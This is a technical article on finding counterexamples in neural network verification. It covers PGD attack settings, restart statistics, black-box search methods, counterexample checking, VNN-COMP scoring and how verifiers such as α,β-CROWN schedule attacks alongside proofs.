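With a constant step size, a search can jump back and forth over a violation. If the margin is |*x* − 0.33| − 0.05, a run that starts at 0 with step size 0.2 moves to 0.2 and then alternates forever between 0.2 and 0.4, where the margins are 0.08 and 0.02. If the step size halves to 0.1 after the run reaches 0.4, the next point is 0.3, which is a violation because its margin is −0.02.

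The first step must be large enough for the run to be able to cross the region. An image attack with a perturbation limit of ε searches a box that is 2ε wide. With a constant step size of ε/4, crossing it takes eight steps. If each step is 0.9 times as long as the last, a run that starts with a step of ε/4 can travel at most 2.5ε, however many steps it takes. With a factor of 0.8, the limit is 1.25ε, so a run that starts near one side can't reach the other.

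In *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos describe several step-size schedules from earlier work. Early attacks kept the step constant, for example at ε/4. Later ones divide it by ten at two points during the run, or lower it along a cosine curve from 2ε to zero. AutoPGD starts at 2ε to explore the whole box and halves the step at certain checkpoints if the objective has stopped improving. It also adds momentum, which carries part of the previous movement into the next step and reduces some of the oscillation.

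The best constant step size depends on the network, according to the same survey. An adaptive schedule is therefore attractive for a verifier that must handle both image classifiers and aircraft controllers without being tuned for each.

More steps help only while a run is still making progress. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* that gradient attacks can get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change raises the margin. The attacks can also follow masked gradients, which are zero or misleading even though a violation exists. In either case, even a very large number of steps doesn't guarantee finding a counterexample.

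Evidence suggests that PGD often stops too early. *E-Globe* (2026) searches for low margins with nonlinear optimisation and reports markedly lower ones than PGD found on MNIST and CIFAR-10, across perturbation limits spanning up to three orders of magnitude. For a verifier, this matters only when PGD stops at a positive margin and the true minimum is negative.

### Other losses

PGD can follow the gradient of a different function and still use the margin to test for success. For image classifiers, Antoniou and colleagues compare three common choices. Here *z*ₜ is the score of the correct class, and the attack tries to increase each loss:

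- Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is −log of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class.
- The margin loss is the highest wrong score minus *z*ₜ, which is the classifier's margin with its sign reversed.
- The difference of logits ratio (DLR) divides the margin loss by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores.

The gradient of cross-entropy can vanish when the network is very confident. If the correct class's raw score leads every other class's by 120 points, each wrong class has a probability of about 10⁻⁵² or less. 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds this to zero, which makes the gradient zero too. The margin loss avoids this problem because it uses the raw scores directly.

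Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant doesn't change DLR. This advantage matters less when PGD uses signed steps, because the same scaling doesn't change the sign of the margin's gradient either. DLR also needs at least three classes, so it doesn't apply to every specification.

If one score's gradient is much larger than the other's, it determines almost every sign in the margin's gradient, and the search may miss an easier route to a counterexample. One remedy Antoniou and colleagues describe is to optimise only one of the two scores for the first half of the run and the full margin for the rest.

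One attack method changes the loss function partway through a run. In a toy problem with three classes, 50 steps with either cross-entropy or the margin loss failed, but a run that switched between them after 25 steps succeeded. The method's developers also tested it on 25 image classifiers, using 100 steps and no restarts, and alternating losses beat using a single loss on all of them. Those classifiers had defences against attacks, so the gain may differ on the controllers and small networks in verification benchmarks.

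For a general specification, the margin built from its assertions remains the simplest default loss. In the unit square, no loss would help below the diagonal, because any loss depends on the input only through the network's output, and the inactive ReLU makes the gradient of that output with respect to the input zero.

### Diversified starts

Random starts can be far apart in the input space and still produce almost identical outputs, and PGD then tends to follow similar routes from all of them. To vary the outputs, Output Diversified Initialization (ODI) picks a random direction in the space of output scores for each restart. It spends the first few steps moving the input so that the outputs shift in that direction, then starts the normal attack from there.

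A later variant, Adaptive AutoAttack, replaces the random directions with ones that have already led to misclassifications, according to Antoniou and colleagues. This suits the evaluation of one classifier on thousands of images. A verifier that starts afresh for each instance has no record of such directions unless it saves one between runs.

ODI also needs a gradient, so a starting point below the diagonal in the example would not move. Starting from the best few of a thousand random samples does work there, because some of the samples almost certainly lie above the diagonal. Their forward passes have already been run.

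### How much restarts help

Let *p* now be the probability that one PGD run from a random start finds a counterexample. It fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the starts are independent, all *R* runs fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴿ.

In the unit square, *p* is 1/2 and five restarts succeed with probability 97%. If *p* is 0.01, thirty restarts succeed with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰, or only 26%. Setting the formula equal to 0.95 and solving for *R* gives

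*R* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298,

so a 95% chance takes about 300 restarts.

If *p* is zero, the formula gives 1 − 1ᴿ = 0 for every *R*, so more runs don't help. The probability *p* is always zero when the property holds. It can also be zero when the property is violated, for instance if a tool starts every run at the centre of the unit square. Half of all random starts would find a counterexample, but this tool will keep failing unless it changes its starting points.

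With truly random starts, *p*, the chance that a run succeeds, is at least the share of inputs that violate the property, because any start among those inputs is already a counterexample. But *p* may still be too small to be useful. In the SAT ReLU case with 400 clauses, it was around 6 × 10⁻²⁴, and ten thousand restarts raise the overall chance of success to only about 6 × 10⁻²⁰.

The value of *p* also differs between instances, which explains why the first few restarts usually settle the most instances. Suppose *p* is 0.5 for half of a set of violated instances and 0.001 for the other half. Ten restarts settle about 50% of the set, and a hundred settle about 55%. The extra ninety add little because the first ten already settle nearly all of the easy half, and even a hundred are too few for most of the hard half.

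After 300 failures, the 95% confidence upper bound on *p* is about 1%. This bound applies only to this particular attack with these settings and doesn't show whether a counterexample exists.

### Searching without gradients

Some methods improve their samples using only the network's outputs. They work with any activation function and can cross flat areas where PGD gets stuck, but they generally need many more forward passes.

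Das and Mohalik (2021), in *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing*, search for a counterexample by repeatedly sampling the input box and shrinking it. On ACAS Xu, each round draws 150 uniform samples from the current box and ranks them by one of the outputs in the specification. The tool picks one of the best samples and one of the five inputs at random, then narrows that input's range to exclude the poorly ranked samples. The search ends when it finds a counterexample, when every range is narrower than 10⁻⁶, or after 60 seconds.

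It found a counterexample on every instance that the verifier nnenum had reported as violated. For property 2 on network 2,9, it took 0.5 seconds, compared with 50 seconds for nnenum and 6 seconds for Neurify, another verifier. The timings are for 2021 tools, but the result fits the high violating shares for property 2.

Ranking samples by one output can move the search away from the violations. Suppose *x* lies between 0 and 1, the outputs are *y*₀ = *x* and *y*₁ = 2*x* − 0.999, and the property requires *y*₀ to exceed *y*₁. The violations are at *x* ≥ 0.999, and the first 150 samples would miss them with probability 86%. A search that tries to lower *y*₀ then shrinks the box towards 0. Ranking by the margin *y*₀ − *y*₁ = 0.999 − *x* would shrink it towards 1.

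Webb and colleagues use adaptive multi-level splitting, which ranks points by their margin. It starts with 10,000 random points and keeps the tenth with the lowest margins. It copies these until there are 10,000 again, then moves each copy through 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that would raise its margin above the current cut-off. It repeats the selection, copying and random steps until the cut-off reaches a violation.

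Each round targets an event about ten times rarer than the last. If a fraction 10⁻¹² of inputs violate the property, the method needs about twelve rounds, or some 120 million forward passes, while plain sampling would need about three trillion. The method found counterexamples for all 172 violated collision properties, including the eight that ten billion random points had missed. It typically took about three seconds.

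### How SobolBox searches

SobolBox combines several of these ideas and treats the network purely as a black box. Ladner and colleagues describe the 2026 version:

1. It reads the input ranges from the specification and generates Sobol points inside them.
2. It tests these points and stops if one is a counterexample.
3. Otherwise, it selects promising areas around the points with the highest and lowest outputs.
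4. It refines these with particle swarm optimisation, in which a group of points moves through the region, each drawn towards its own best position so far and the best that any of them has found.
5. It improves the results with L-BFGS-B, a local method that estimates the curvature of a function from recent gradients and respects the limits of a box.
6. It tests the refined points and searches around them with Sign-OPT, an attack that needs only the network's decision at each point and looks for the direction in which the decision changes soonest.

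In its mode for binary problems, a discrete optimiser replaces the refinement.

This design suits networks with few inputs because a black-box tool has to estimate each gradient in step 5 by changing the inputs one at a time. This takes at least six forward passes for five inputs and 3,073 for a CIFAR-sized picture, whereas a single backward pass would give the exact gradient. SobolBox's Sobol generator also supports at most 21,201 inputs, far fewer than the about 150,000 in the benchmark for VGGNet16, a large image classifier.

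*SobolBox* (Das, 2026) describes an earlier version of the tool that used only Sobol points and L-BFGS-B. Its predecessor, BoxRL-NNV, used 20 Latin hypercube samples per input. As *BoxRL-NNV* (Das, 2025) describes the algorithm, it tested only the original samples as counterexamples, so it could still return "unknown" even if L-BFGS-B had moved a point into a violation. SobolBox now tests the refined points, which takes one forward pass per point.

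Both tools can also answer "holds", but this answer is not a proof. They take the lowest and highest value they have found for each output and check whether any combination within those ranges would violate the property. The true ranges may be wider, because the search may have missed the extremes. In the tests Das reports, BoxRL-NNV answered "holds" for property 2 on ACAS Xu network 4,1, although Das and Mohalik had already found counterexamples to that property on the same network.

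## Checking a counterexample before reporting it

An input at which the attack computes a negative margin is only a candidate counterexample. The attack usually runs a copy of the network on a GPU in a machine-learning library such as PyTorch, using 32-bit arithmetic. VNN-COMP runs the original network file, in the standard ONNX format, on a CPU with ONNX Runtime. A candidate can count as a counterexample in the first setting but not in the second, and the tool may then lose 150 points even if the network does violate the property.

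### How a candidate can fail

PGD clips every coordinate to its range, so many candidates lie exactly on a limit, where even a tiny rounding error can put them outside the region. For example, if the specification gives an upper limit of 0.1, the nearest 32-bit floating-point number is about 0.1000000015, so an input clipped to that number lies just outside the region. Printing too few digits causes larger errors. A limit of 1/255 is 0.0039215686…, which rounds up to 0.003922 at six decimal places. An attack that searches a rescaled cube, as DNNF does, can also cross a limit when it converts a point back to the original units.

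Rounding inside the network matters when the margin is close to zero. In the unit-square example, the margin is 1 − 2·ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1). At *x*₁ = 0.75 and *x*₂ = 0.75 + 2⁻²⁴, both of which are exact 32-bit numbers, the true margin is −2⁻²³, or about −0.00000012, so the point is a counterexample. A program that first adds *x*₁ and *x*₂ has to round the sum to 1.5 and gets a margin of exactly zero. A program that subtracts 1 from *x*₁ before adding *x*₂ makes no rounding error and gets the true margin.

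A network layer may add up thousands of terms, and GPUs, CPUs and software libraries add them in different orders. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same counterexample could produce different outputs on different hardware. Some candidates violated the property on the machine that found them but not on the one that checked them. The organisers had not noticed this problem in earlier years.

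A tool can also make errors on exact ties, which are violations under ≤ but not under <. If it treats every < as ≤, it will report false counterexamples. Treating every ≤ as < makes it reject true ones, including every counterexample on SAT ReLU, because they all have a margin of exactly zero.

A tool can also spoil a correct counterexample while writing the file, for example by listing the inputs in the wrong order or writing rescaled values instead of the original ones. Competition files are also supposed to contain the network's outputs. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) report in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* that some tools left these out or gave values that differed from ONNX Runtime's. The organisers decided to ignore the submitted outputs and recompute them from the inputs, and have done so since.

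### A checking procedure

A tool can catch all these faults by testing the finished file in the same way as the competition.

1. **Clip.** Undo any rescaling, then return the candidate to the original region. Round lower limits up and upper limits down to the nearest number that the input format can represent.
2. **Write and reread.** Write the counterexample file, read it back and use only those values from here on. Nine significant digits are enough to recover any 32-bit number.
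3. **Rerun.** Run the original ONNX file on these values in the reference runtime, on a CPU.
4. **Test.** Evaluate the original assertions about inputs and outputs, with ≤ and < exactly as the specification has them. The attack's own loss is no substitute.
5. **Decide.** If the candidate passes comfortably, answer "violated". If it barely passes or narrowly fails, save it and continue the attack from that point to find a safer margin.
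6. **Fall back.** If time for the attack runs out, report a saved candidate that passed step 4. If there is none, go on to the proof stage.

The safety margin in step 5 should exceed the difference between the two programs' results. If each output can differ by up to δ, the gap between two outputs can shift by up to 2δ. A tool can estimate δ by running a few hundred inputs through both programs. If the largest difference is 0.000003, a margin below −0.000006 in one program will probably still be negative in the other.

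An attack that stops at the first negative margin tends to stop just past the boundary, so running it a little longer often reaches a safer margin. In the unit-square example, one more PGD step of size 0.2 moves the point to about (0.95, 0.95), where the margin is −0.8.

SAT ReLU has no counterexamples with a safer margin, but its counterexamples are exact. At an input of 0.9999999, the second output is about 0.0000001, above the allowed maximum of zero. Rounding the input to 1 makes the output exactly zero, and the network then calculates with small whole numbers, which cause no rounding errors.

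### The 2026 rules

In VNN-COMP, a tool that answers "violated" must submit an input that proves it. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues fixed the versions of ONNX Runtime, ONNX and Python, and ran every submitted input on the CPU of the machine type that the tool's developers had chosen. They sorted the results as follows.

| Submitted input | Recomputed outputs | Points | Can refute another tool's "holds"? |
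|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly inside the region | Meet the violation condition exactly | 10 | Yes |
| Exactly inside the region | Miss it by at most 0.0001 | 10 | No |
| Exactly inside the region | Miss it by more than 0.0001 | −150 | No |
| Outside the region, or missing | Not considered | −150 | No |

The middle category protects tools whose counterexamples are mathematically valid but fail in the reference run because of rounding. It can't distinguish these counterexamples from candidates that were never valid. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run has rounding errors of its own, so keeping the software unchanged makes borderline decisions repeatable but not necessarily right. Because the tolerance is absolute, its effect depends on the network. A difference of 0.0001 is negligible between scores near 10, but large if all the outputs lie within 0.001 of each other.

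### When contradictory answers both count

Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance on the specification as a whole, which can change whether a property holds. Suppose a network returns its input unchanged, the input lies between 0 and 1, and an output of at least 1.00005 counts as a violation. The property holds, because the output never exceeds 1. But with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the input, *x* = 1.00008 is an acceptable counterexample. One tool can prove the original property while another refutes the relaxed one, and both answers count as correct.

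Removing the tolerance created a different problem in 2025. Kaulen and colleagues scored all the results twice, once with no tolerance and once with a tolerance of 0.000001. Fewer results were marked incorrect with no tolerance, because a "holds" answer counts as wrong only if some tool has an accepted counterexample, and the stricter check accepts fewer counterexamples.

| Tool | Incorrect, no tolerance | Incorrect, with tolerance | Benchmark responsible for the difference |
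|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | safeNLP |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | SoundnessBench |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | CIFAR-100 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | SoundnessBench |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | MetaRoom |

The benchmark safeNLP has 1,080 instances about small networks that classify sentences, for example to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. With no tolerance in the check, SobolBox received credit for 795 "holds" answers and α,β-CROWN for 647 "violated" answers. These total 1,442, so the two tools must have earned points for opposite answers on at least 362 instances. Apparently, a counterexample that narrowly failed the check could no longer refute a "holds" answer, but the tool that submitted it still received points for it.

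Without the tolerance, NNV came first on the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, with 190 "holds" answers and 1,900 points. With it, 19 of those answers counted as errors and NNV's total fell to −1,140.

The 2026 rules make such contradictions rarer but still allow them. In the toy example, an input of exactly 1 is inside the region, and its output misses the violation condition by 0.00005. A tool that submits this input gets 10 points, and so does a tool that proves the property. This seems to have happened on an adaptive cruise control benchmark with 50 instances. Ladner and colleagues credit α,β-CROWN with 34 "holds" answers there and Vibecheck with 17 "violated" answers, and neither tool lost any points. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, both tools earned points for opposite answers on at least one instance.

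### What a doubtful answer is worth

If an answer is correct with probability *p*, its expected score is

10*p* − 150(1 − *p*) = 160*p* − 150.

An "unknown" scores zero, so answering raises the expected score only if *p* is above 150/160, or 93.75%. One wrong answer cancels fifteen correct ones. Müller and colleagues report a penalty of 100 points in 2022, which puts that year's threshold at 100/110, or about 91%, ignoring small bonuses for speed.

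SobolBox fell below the threshold on the 2026 benchmark cGAN, which tests image-generating networks. It answered all 21 instances and got 19 right, an accuracy of 90.5%. The 19 correct answers earned 190 points and the two errors lost 300, for a total of −110. If it had answered "unknown" on those two instances, it would have scored 95% of the best tool's points.

The threshold is higher if the tool still has time for a proof. Suppose continuing would settle the instance correctly with probability *q* and otherwise end in "unknown". The expected score from continuing is then 10*q* points, so answering immediately has a higher expected score only if *p* exceeds (150 + 10*q*)/160. For *q* = 0.5, that is about 96.9%.

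A tool rarely needs to risk a wrong "violated" answer, because checking the counterexample takes little more than one forward pass. For "holds", *p* is the probability that no other tool submits a valid counterexample, which can happen even if the property is false.

The overall ranking converts a tool's points on each benchmark into a score from 0 to 100 relative to the best tool, and counts negative totals as zero. As a result, once a tool is far below zero on a benchmark, further errors there don't affect its rank.

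### Rejected answers in 2026

Agate had 955 incorrect or unsupported results in the regular track, more than five times as many as all the other tools combined. It received credit for 254 "holds" answers and no "violated" answers. Its developer attributes part of the poor result to a last-minute bug that produced invalid files when preparing counterexamples for submission.

The totals fit this explanation. On safeNLP, Agate had 661 errors, and the two best tools found counterexamples on 662 instances. The numbers were 46 and 47 on ACAS Xu, and 12 and 12 on TLLVerifyBench. Agate's attack therefore probably found real violations, which the faulty code then spoiled.

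At least 14 errors need another explanation, because they fell on instances where other tools proved the property:

- On a benchmark of neural networks for computer systems, α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties, but Agate had one error.
- On a power-grid benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved 62 of 69 properties, so at most seven of Agate's 15 errors can have been real violations.
- On cGAN, α,β-CROWN proved eight of 21 properties, so at most 13 of Agate's 18 errors can have been real violations.

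Agate also didn't support strict inequalities at the time, which may explain some of these errors, though Ladner and colleagues don't trace them individually. If Agate had reread and tested each counterexample file, it would have answered "unknown" wherever its counterexample was rejected. With no false claims and no penalties, its "holds" answers would have given it an overall score of about 80 instead of zero, which would still have placed it last.

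NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, had 94 incorrect results, 86 on safeNLP and eight on SoundnessBench. Ladner and colleagues give no cause, and the totals don't show whether the errors were rejected counterexamples or false "holds" answers. The competition reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code for 2025, when it had no errors on safeNLP. But the safeNLP instances and the checking rules changed between the two years. The verifier nnenum also went from no errors on safeNLP to 54. Stricter checking of the inputs could explain both increases, but nnenum's code also changed.

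NeuralSAT finished fourth instead of third because of these errors. They pushed its totals on both benchmarks below zero, so it received no points for 990 correct answers. If it had answered "unknown" on the 94 instances, its overall score would have risen from 1,725.5 to about 1,866, putting it ahead of PyRAT.

### Answering "holds" because an attack failed

The opposite error is to treat a failed search for a counterexample as proof that the property holds, as SobolBox does. Its developer describes its "holds" answers as high-confidence but unsound.

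How much confidence a failed attack justifies depends on the benchmark. If a share *v* of the instances is violated and the attack finds a share *d* of those violations, the probability that the property holds after a failed attack is

(1 − *v*) / (1 − *vd*).

Based on α,β-CROWN's answers on safeNLP in 2025, *v* was 647/1,080, or 60%. SobolBox found 215 of the 647 violations, so *d* was 33%, and the formula gives a probability of only 50%. At that probability, each "holds" answer has an expected score of −70. To reach 93.75%, an attack would have to find about 96% of the violations.

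The actual results were close to this estimate. With the small tolerance, 413 of SobolBox's "holds" answers on safeNLP counted as correct, and the tool had 403 errors there. At least 382 of those errors were "holds" answers, because they had earned points without the tolerance.

Another 33 of SobolBox's 437 errors that year were on SAT ReLU, and these were more likely rejected counterexamples. Half of the benchmark's 100 properties hold by construction, so a tool that answered "holds" after every failed attack would have been right on many of them, yet SobolBox received no credit for "holds" there. In 2026, SobolBox gave no credited "holds" answers on safeNLP or SAT ReLU, and its errors fell to two.

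CGDTest, which finished fifth of eleven tools in 2022, raises the same issue. Müller and colleagues mention no proof method in describing the tool, so a "holds" answer from it can only mean that its search found no counterexample. Under that year's rules, that answer would still have earned 10 points unless another tool submitted a valid counterexample.

The same loophole remains on benchmarks where nobody finds counterexamples. The designers of a 200-instance benchmark on vision transformers, a type of image classifier, removed most instances on which PGD had found a counterexample with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts. Kaulen and colleagues warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers. No tool received credit for a counterexample on it in 2025 or 2026, so a program that always answered "holds" would have earned full points. In 2026, the verifier ACT received credit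 for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN, the next best, received credit for 123. The scores alone can't show whether ACT had valid proofs for the other 77.

Errors in the proof stage can also produce a false "holds". In their 2024 report, Brix and colleagues describe such a case in Marabou, which passed some problems to the commercial optimiser Gurobi. On the vision-transformer benchmark, Gurobi could report that no solution existed where counterexamples were expected. The α,β-CROWN team discovered the fault. An attack can help expose such errors, because the output for every input it tries must lie within the proven bounds. ACT checks this automatically, and a single output outside the bounds shows that the proof contains an error.

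## Where existing verifiers place the attack

A verifier can run the attack before it computes any bounds, after a quick bounding pass, in parallel with the proof, or repeatedly while it splits the problem. The timing affects how soon the verifier reaches an answer and which results each stage can use from the other. It doesn't affect whether the answer is correct, as long as the verifier checks its counterexamples and computes sound bounds.

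### Attack before any bounds

In the simplest arrangement, the attack searches the whole input region, and the tool computes bounds only if that search fails. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered in the 2026 competition, does little else:

1. Run PGD and answer "violated" if it finds a counterexample.
2. Compute a lower bound on the margin with CROWN, a bound propagation method that works backwards from the output and expresses the bound as a linear function of the input. Answer "holds" if the bound is above zero.
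3. Tighten the bound with α-CROWN, which uses gradient steps to improve CROWN's linear approximations of the ReLUs, and test it again.
4. Otherwise, answer "unknown".

SuperSimple never splits a problem, so all its "violated" answers come from attacks alone. According to Ladner and colleagues, the tool is meant partly to identify benchmarks that have become too easy to reveal differences between the stronger verifiers.

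MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions* includes an example of a similar pipeline. It combines a PGD attack using 100 restarts with CROWN bounds, without splitting. The inputs are 20 images of handwritten digits, and each pixel may change by up to 0.01. The result is "violated" for 13 images, "holds" for four and undecided for three, which would have needed a longer search. CROWN only computes lower and upper bounds, so the attack must have supplied the 13 counterexamples.

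NNV, from Vanderbilt University, runs a fixed number of simulations instead of PGD before it computes a set containing all possible outputs. Ladner and colleagues describe three levels of precision for this set: a relaxed approximation, a tighter one and, where possible, an exact analysis. NNV moves up a level whenever the current set is too loose to prove the property. For some benchmarks, its developers start at a higher level, depending on the size of the network and the input. The exact analysis can construct the complete set of counterexamples, so it can find violations that the simulations missed.

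An attack run before proof search has no bounds to guide it, but even a failed attack can help the proof. Suppose the lowest margin it reaches is 0.02. The true minimum is then at most 0.02, so a lower bound can prove the property only if it comes within 0.02 of that minimum. On such an instance, a tool could skip its loosest bounding methods. The attack also shows which wrong class came closest to winning. Bounding that class first may expose a violation sooner, but it won't shorten the proof when the property holds, because the proof must rule out every class.

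### Quick bounds before the attack

A tool that starts with quick bounds can skip the attack altogether when the proof is easy. The steps are:

1. Compute bounds over the whole region and answer "holds" if they are sufficient.
2. Drop every part of the violation condition that the bounds have ruled out.
3. Attack the remaining parts.
4. If the attack fails, start splitting from the bounds already computed.

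Step 2 can save a lot of work on a classifier with 100 classes. If the bounds rule out 90 of the 99 wrong classes, a targeted attack needs nine runs instead of 99, or it can take eleven times as many steps on each remaining class for the same total number of steps.

A verifier can also use its bounds to choose where to look for a counterexample. CROWN produces a linear function that lies below the margin everywhere in the region. This function is lowest where each input with a positive coefficient is at its lower limit and each input with a negative coefficient is at its upper limit. One forward pass then shows whether this point is a counterexample.

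In the unit-square example, the margin is 1 − 2·ReLU(*z*) with *z* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1. Since *z* ranges from −1 to 1, ReLU(*z*) is at most (*z* + 1)/2, so the margin is at least 1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂. This linear bound is lowest at (1, 1), which is a counterexample with a margin of −1. The bound has a slope everywhere, including at the centre of the square, where PGD gets stuck. On a deep network, the bound may be far below the true margin, so its lowest point is often useful only as a starting point for PGD.

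Whether to start with bounds or an attack depends on how many instances each settles per second. Suppose the attack takes *a* seconds on average and settles a share *v* of the instances, while the quick bounds take *b* seconds and settle a share *h*. The average time for both stages is

attack first: *a* + (1 − *v*)·*b*

bounds first: *b* + (1 − *h*)·*a*.

Suppose an attack takes *a* seconds per instance and settles a fraction *v* of the instances, while computing bounds takes *b* seconds and settles a fraction *h*. Attacking first is faster on average if *v*/*a* is greater than *h*/*b*. For example, if the attack takes one second and settles 25% of the instances, while computing bounds takes 0.1 seconds and settles 50%, attacking first takes 1.075 seconds on average and bounding first takes 0.6. On a large image classifier, computing bounds might take five seconds and settle 20%, while a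 one-second attack settles 40%. Attacking first then takes 4 seconds on average and bounding first takes 5.8.

### Attack and proof in parallel

A tool can avoid choosing an order by starting the attack and the proof search at the same time and stopping when either produces an answer. Agate did this in the 2026 competition, running a simple adversarial attack alongside interval arithmetic with input splitting. Both used the GPU except on very small models.

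If the two stages have separate processors, the tool takes only as long as the faster one. On a shared GPU, each slows the other down. Suppose a proof needs 60 seconds of GPU time, and both stages run at half speed while they share the GPU. If the attack runs until the proof finishes, the proof takes 120 seconds, which would exceed a 100-second limit. If the attack stops after ten seconds, the proof has completed five seconds of its work and finishes at 65 seconds. Running a five-second attack before the proof would also take 65 seconds in total.

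Running the attack and the proof search in parallel is faster when the proof is short. A proof that needs one second of GPU time finishes after two seconds, instead of starting only after the five-second attack ends.

The two stages could also exchange results while they run, with the proof search sending the attack the regions it has not settled and the attack sending back the points with the lowest margins. Ladner and colleagues mention no such exchange in Agate. Agate's poor result is weak evidence about parallel designs, since a bug spoiled its counterexample files and its bounding method was basic.

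### Attack during splitting

A violation is often easier to find after the verifier has started to split the region. In the unit square, the violating inputs cover 1/8 of the area. Splitting the range of *x*₁ at 0.5 leaves all of them in the right half, where they cover 1/4. Splitting the range of *x*₂ as well leaves them all in the top-right quarter, where they cover half.

Splitting also gives PGD new starting points. The gradient is zero at the centre of the square but nonzero at the centre of the right half, (0.75, 0.5). From there, one step of size 0.2 leads to (0.95, 0.7), a counterexample with a margin of −0.3.

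A verifier with repeated attacks cycles through these steps:

1. Bound a batch of subregions and drop those whose lower bound is above zero.
2. Attack the subregions that remain.
3. If no counterexample appears, split them and repeat.

The attack can use what the proof has established so far. It skips regions where the property is already proved, and it can start from the points that minimize the latest linear bounds.

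Attacking each subregion is simplest when the tool splits input ranges, because every subregion is still a box. Splitting on a ReLU adds a condition on a hidden neuron, which clipping the input cannot enforce. The attack can ignore that condition and search the original box, since a counterexample anywhere in that box disproves the property.

The drawback of attacking every subregion is the amount of computation. Li, Zhong and colleagues report in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) that their verifier can process tens of thousands of subregions at once. A single 100-step PGD run in each of 10,000 subregions takes a million gradient steps. They also note that one backward bounding pass takes about as long as a backward gradient pass. A tool could therefore split a subregion several times and bound all the pieces in the time one PGD run takes.

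OVAL, a verifier from the University of Oxford, used a branch-and-bound method with three components, which were a bounding method, a splitting rule and a search for counterexamples. For the search, OVAL's developers adapted MI-FGSM, a gradient attack with momentum, to general properties. VERAPAK, from Utah State University, tests representative points in each region before it tries to verify the whole region. If the result is unknown, it divides the region and repeats both steps. In 2022 it stopped after the first round that produced a counterexample, by which time it had usually found 20 to 50.

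MN-BaB also tests for violations inside its branch-and-bound loop. In the pseudocode in ETH SRI's blog post, a bounding function returns a lower and an upper bound for each subproblem, and the loop ends with "violated" if the upper bound is below zero. An attack could supply this upper bound, but the post doesn't explain how MN-BaB computes it. Neither the post nor the tool's entry in the competition report by Müller and colleagues describes PGD or a separate attack stage.

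Two other designs extend the search for counterexamples further into the proof. Eager falsification divides the problem into independent subproblems and starts with those most likely to contain a violation. Suppose there are ten subproblems that each take ten seconds to solve, and one contains a violation. Finding it takes 55 seconds on average in random order, but ten seconds if the ranking puts that subproblem first. If the property holds, the order makes no difference, because the tool must solve all ten. Ladner and colleagues list eager falsification among the ideas behind the search in ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales.

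CLEVEREST-NN attacks a simplified version of the network with PGD. If a counterexample on the simplified network also works on the original, the property is violated. If it doesn't, the tool makes the simplified network more precise and attacks again. It runs the slower formal check only when PGD finds nothing. The attack therefore helps even when the property holds, because it can show that a simplification is too coarse without the formal check.

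### α,β-CROWN's attack settings

The order of the stages is adjustable in α,β-CROWN. Li and colleagues describe the usual order for control problems, such as proving that a controller is stable:

1. Run PGD from a large batch of starting points.
2. If it finds nothing, compute bounds once without splitting.
3. If these are inconclusive, start branch-and-bound, using the bounds on the hidden neurons from step 2, and search for counterexamples in the subregions along the way.

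They add that users can combine the stages in other orders, depending on the property and on efficiency. The setting `pgd_order` controls this. MathWorks, which offers a MATLAB interface to the tool, lists five values without defining them, but their names and the order of the stages suggest the following meanings:

- `before`, the default, attacks before the quick bounding pass.
- `after` attacks once that pass has failed to settle the instance.
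- `middle` probably attacks partway through the pass, for example between CROWN and the slower α-CROWN.
- `input_bab` attacks during branch-and-bound on the input ranges.
- `skip` turns the attack off, which makes sense if a benchmark's designers have already removed every instance that PGD can break.

MathWorks gives these defaults for the attack itself:

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
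| Steps | 100 | Length of each PGD run |
| Restarts | 64 | Number of random starting points |
| Step size | 1/8 of the input range | Length of the first step |
| Decay | 0.99 | Factor that shortens later steps |
| Early stop | On | Ends the attack at the first counterexample |
| `attack_patience` | Apparently 10⁸ seconds | Delay before PGD starts during input splitting |

With these settings, the attack takes up to 6,400 gradient steps. If the decay applies after every step and the steps are signed, a run can travel about eight times the width of the region, but its last step is still 4.6% of that width, so the run may step over a very narrow violation.

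A delay of 10⁸ seconds is more than three years, so by default PGD never starts during input splitting. To get the repeated search that Li and colleagues describe, users presumably lower this value or choose `input_bab`. Other options replace plain PGD with a version that diversifies the outputs, or add a loss term whose weight shrinks during the run.

α,β-CROWN also includes BaB-Attack, which uses branch-and-bound purely to find counterexamples. Zhang, in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*, tested it on instances that no verifier could prove and that PGD had failed to break with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts. That makes it a tool for the difficult cases that remain after a standard attack.

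### The ACAS Xu configuration

The developers of α,β-CROWN published a separate configuration for ACAS Xu in their files for the 2023 competition. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* reproduces it. It sets `pgd_order` to `after`, the number of restarts to 10,000 and `attack_patience` to 80. The tool splits input ranges instead of ReLUs and bounds up to 1,000 subregions in a batch. With the competition's limit of 116 seconds, the schedule is:

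| Elapsed time | Bounding method | Input range to split | PGD on subregions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 seconds | CROWN | The widest | No |
| 20–80 seconds | α-CROWN | The one with the most influence on the bound | No |
| 80–116 seconds | α-CROWN | The one with the most influence on the bound | Yes |

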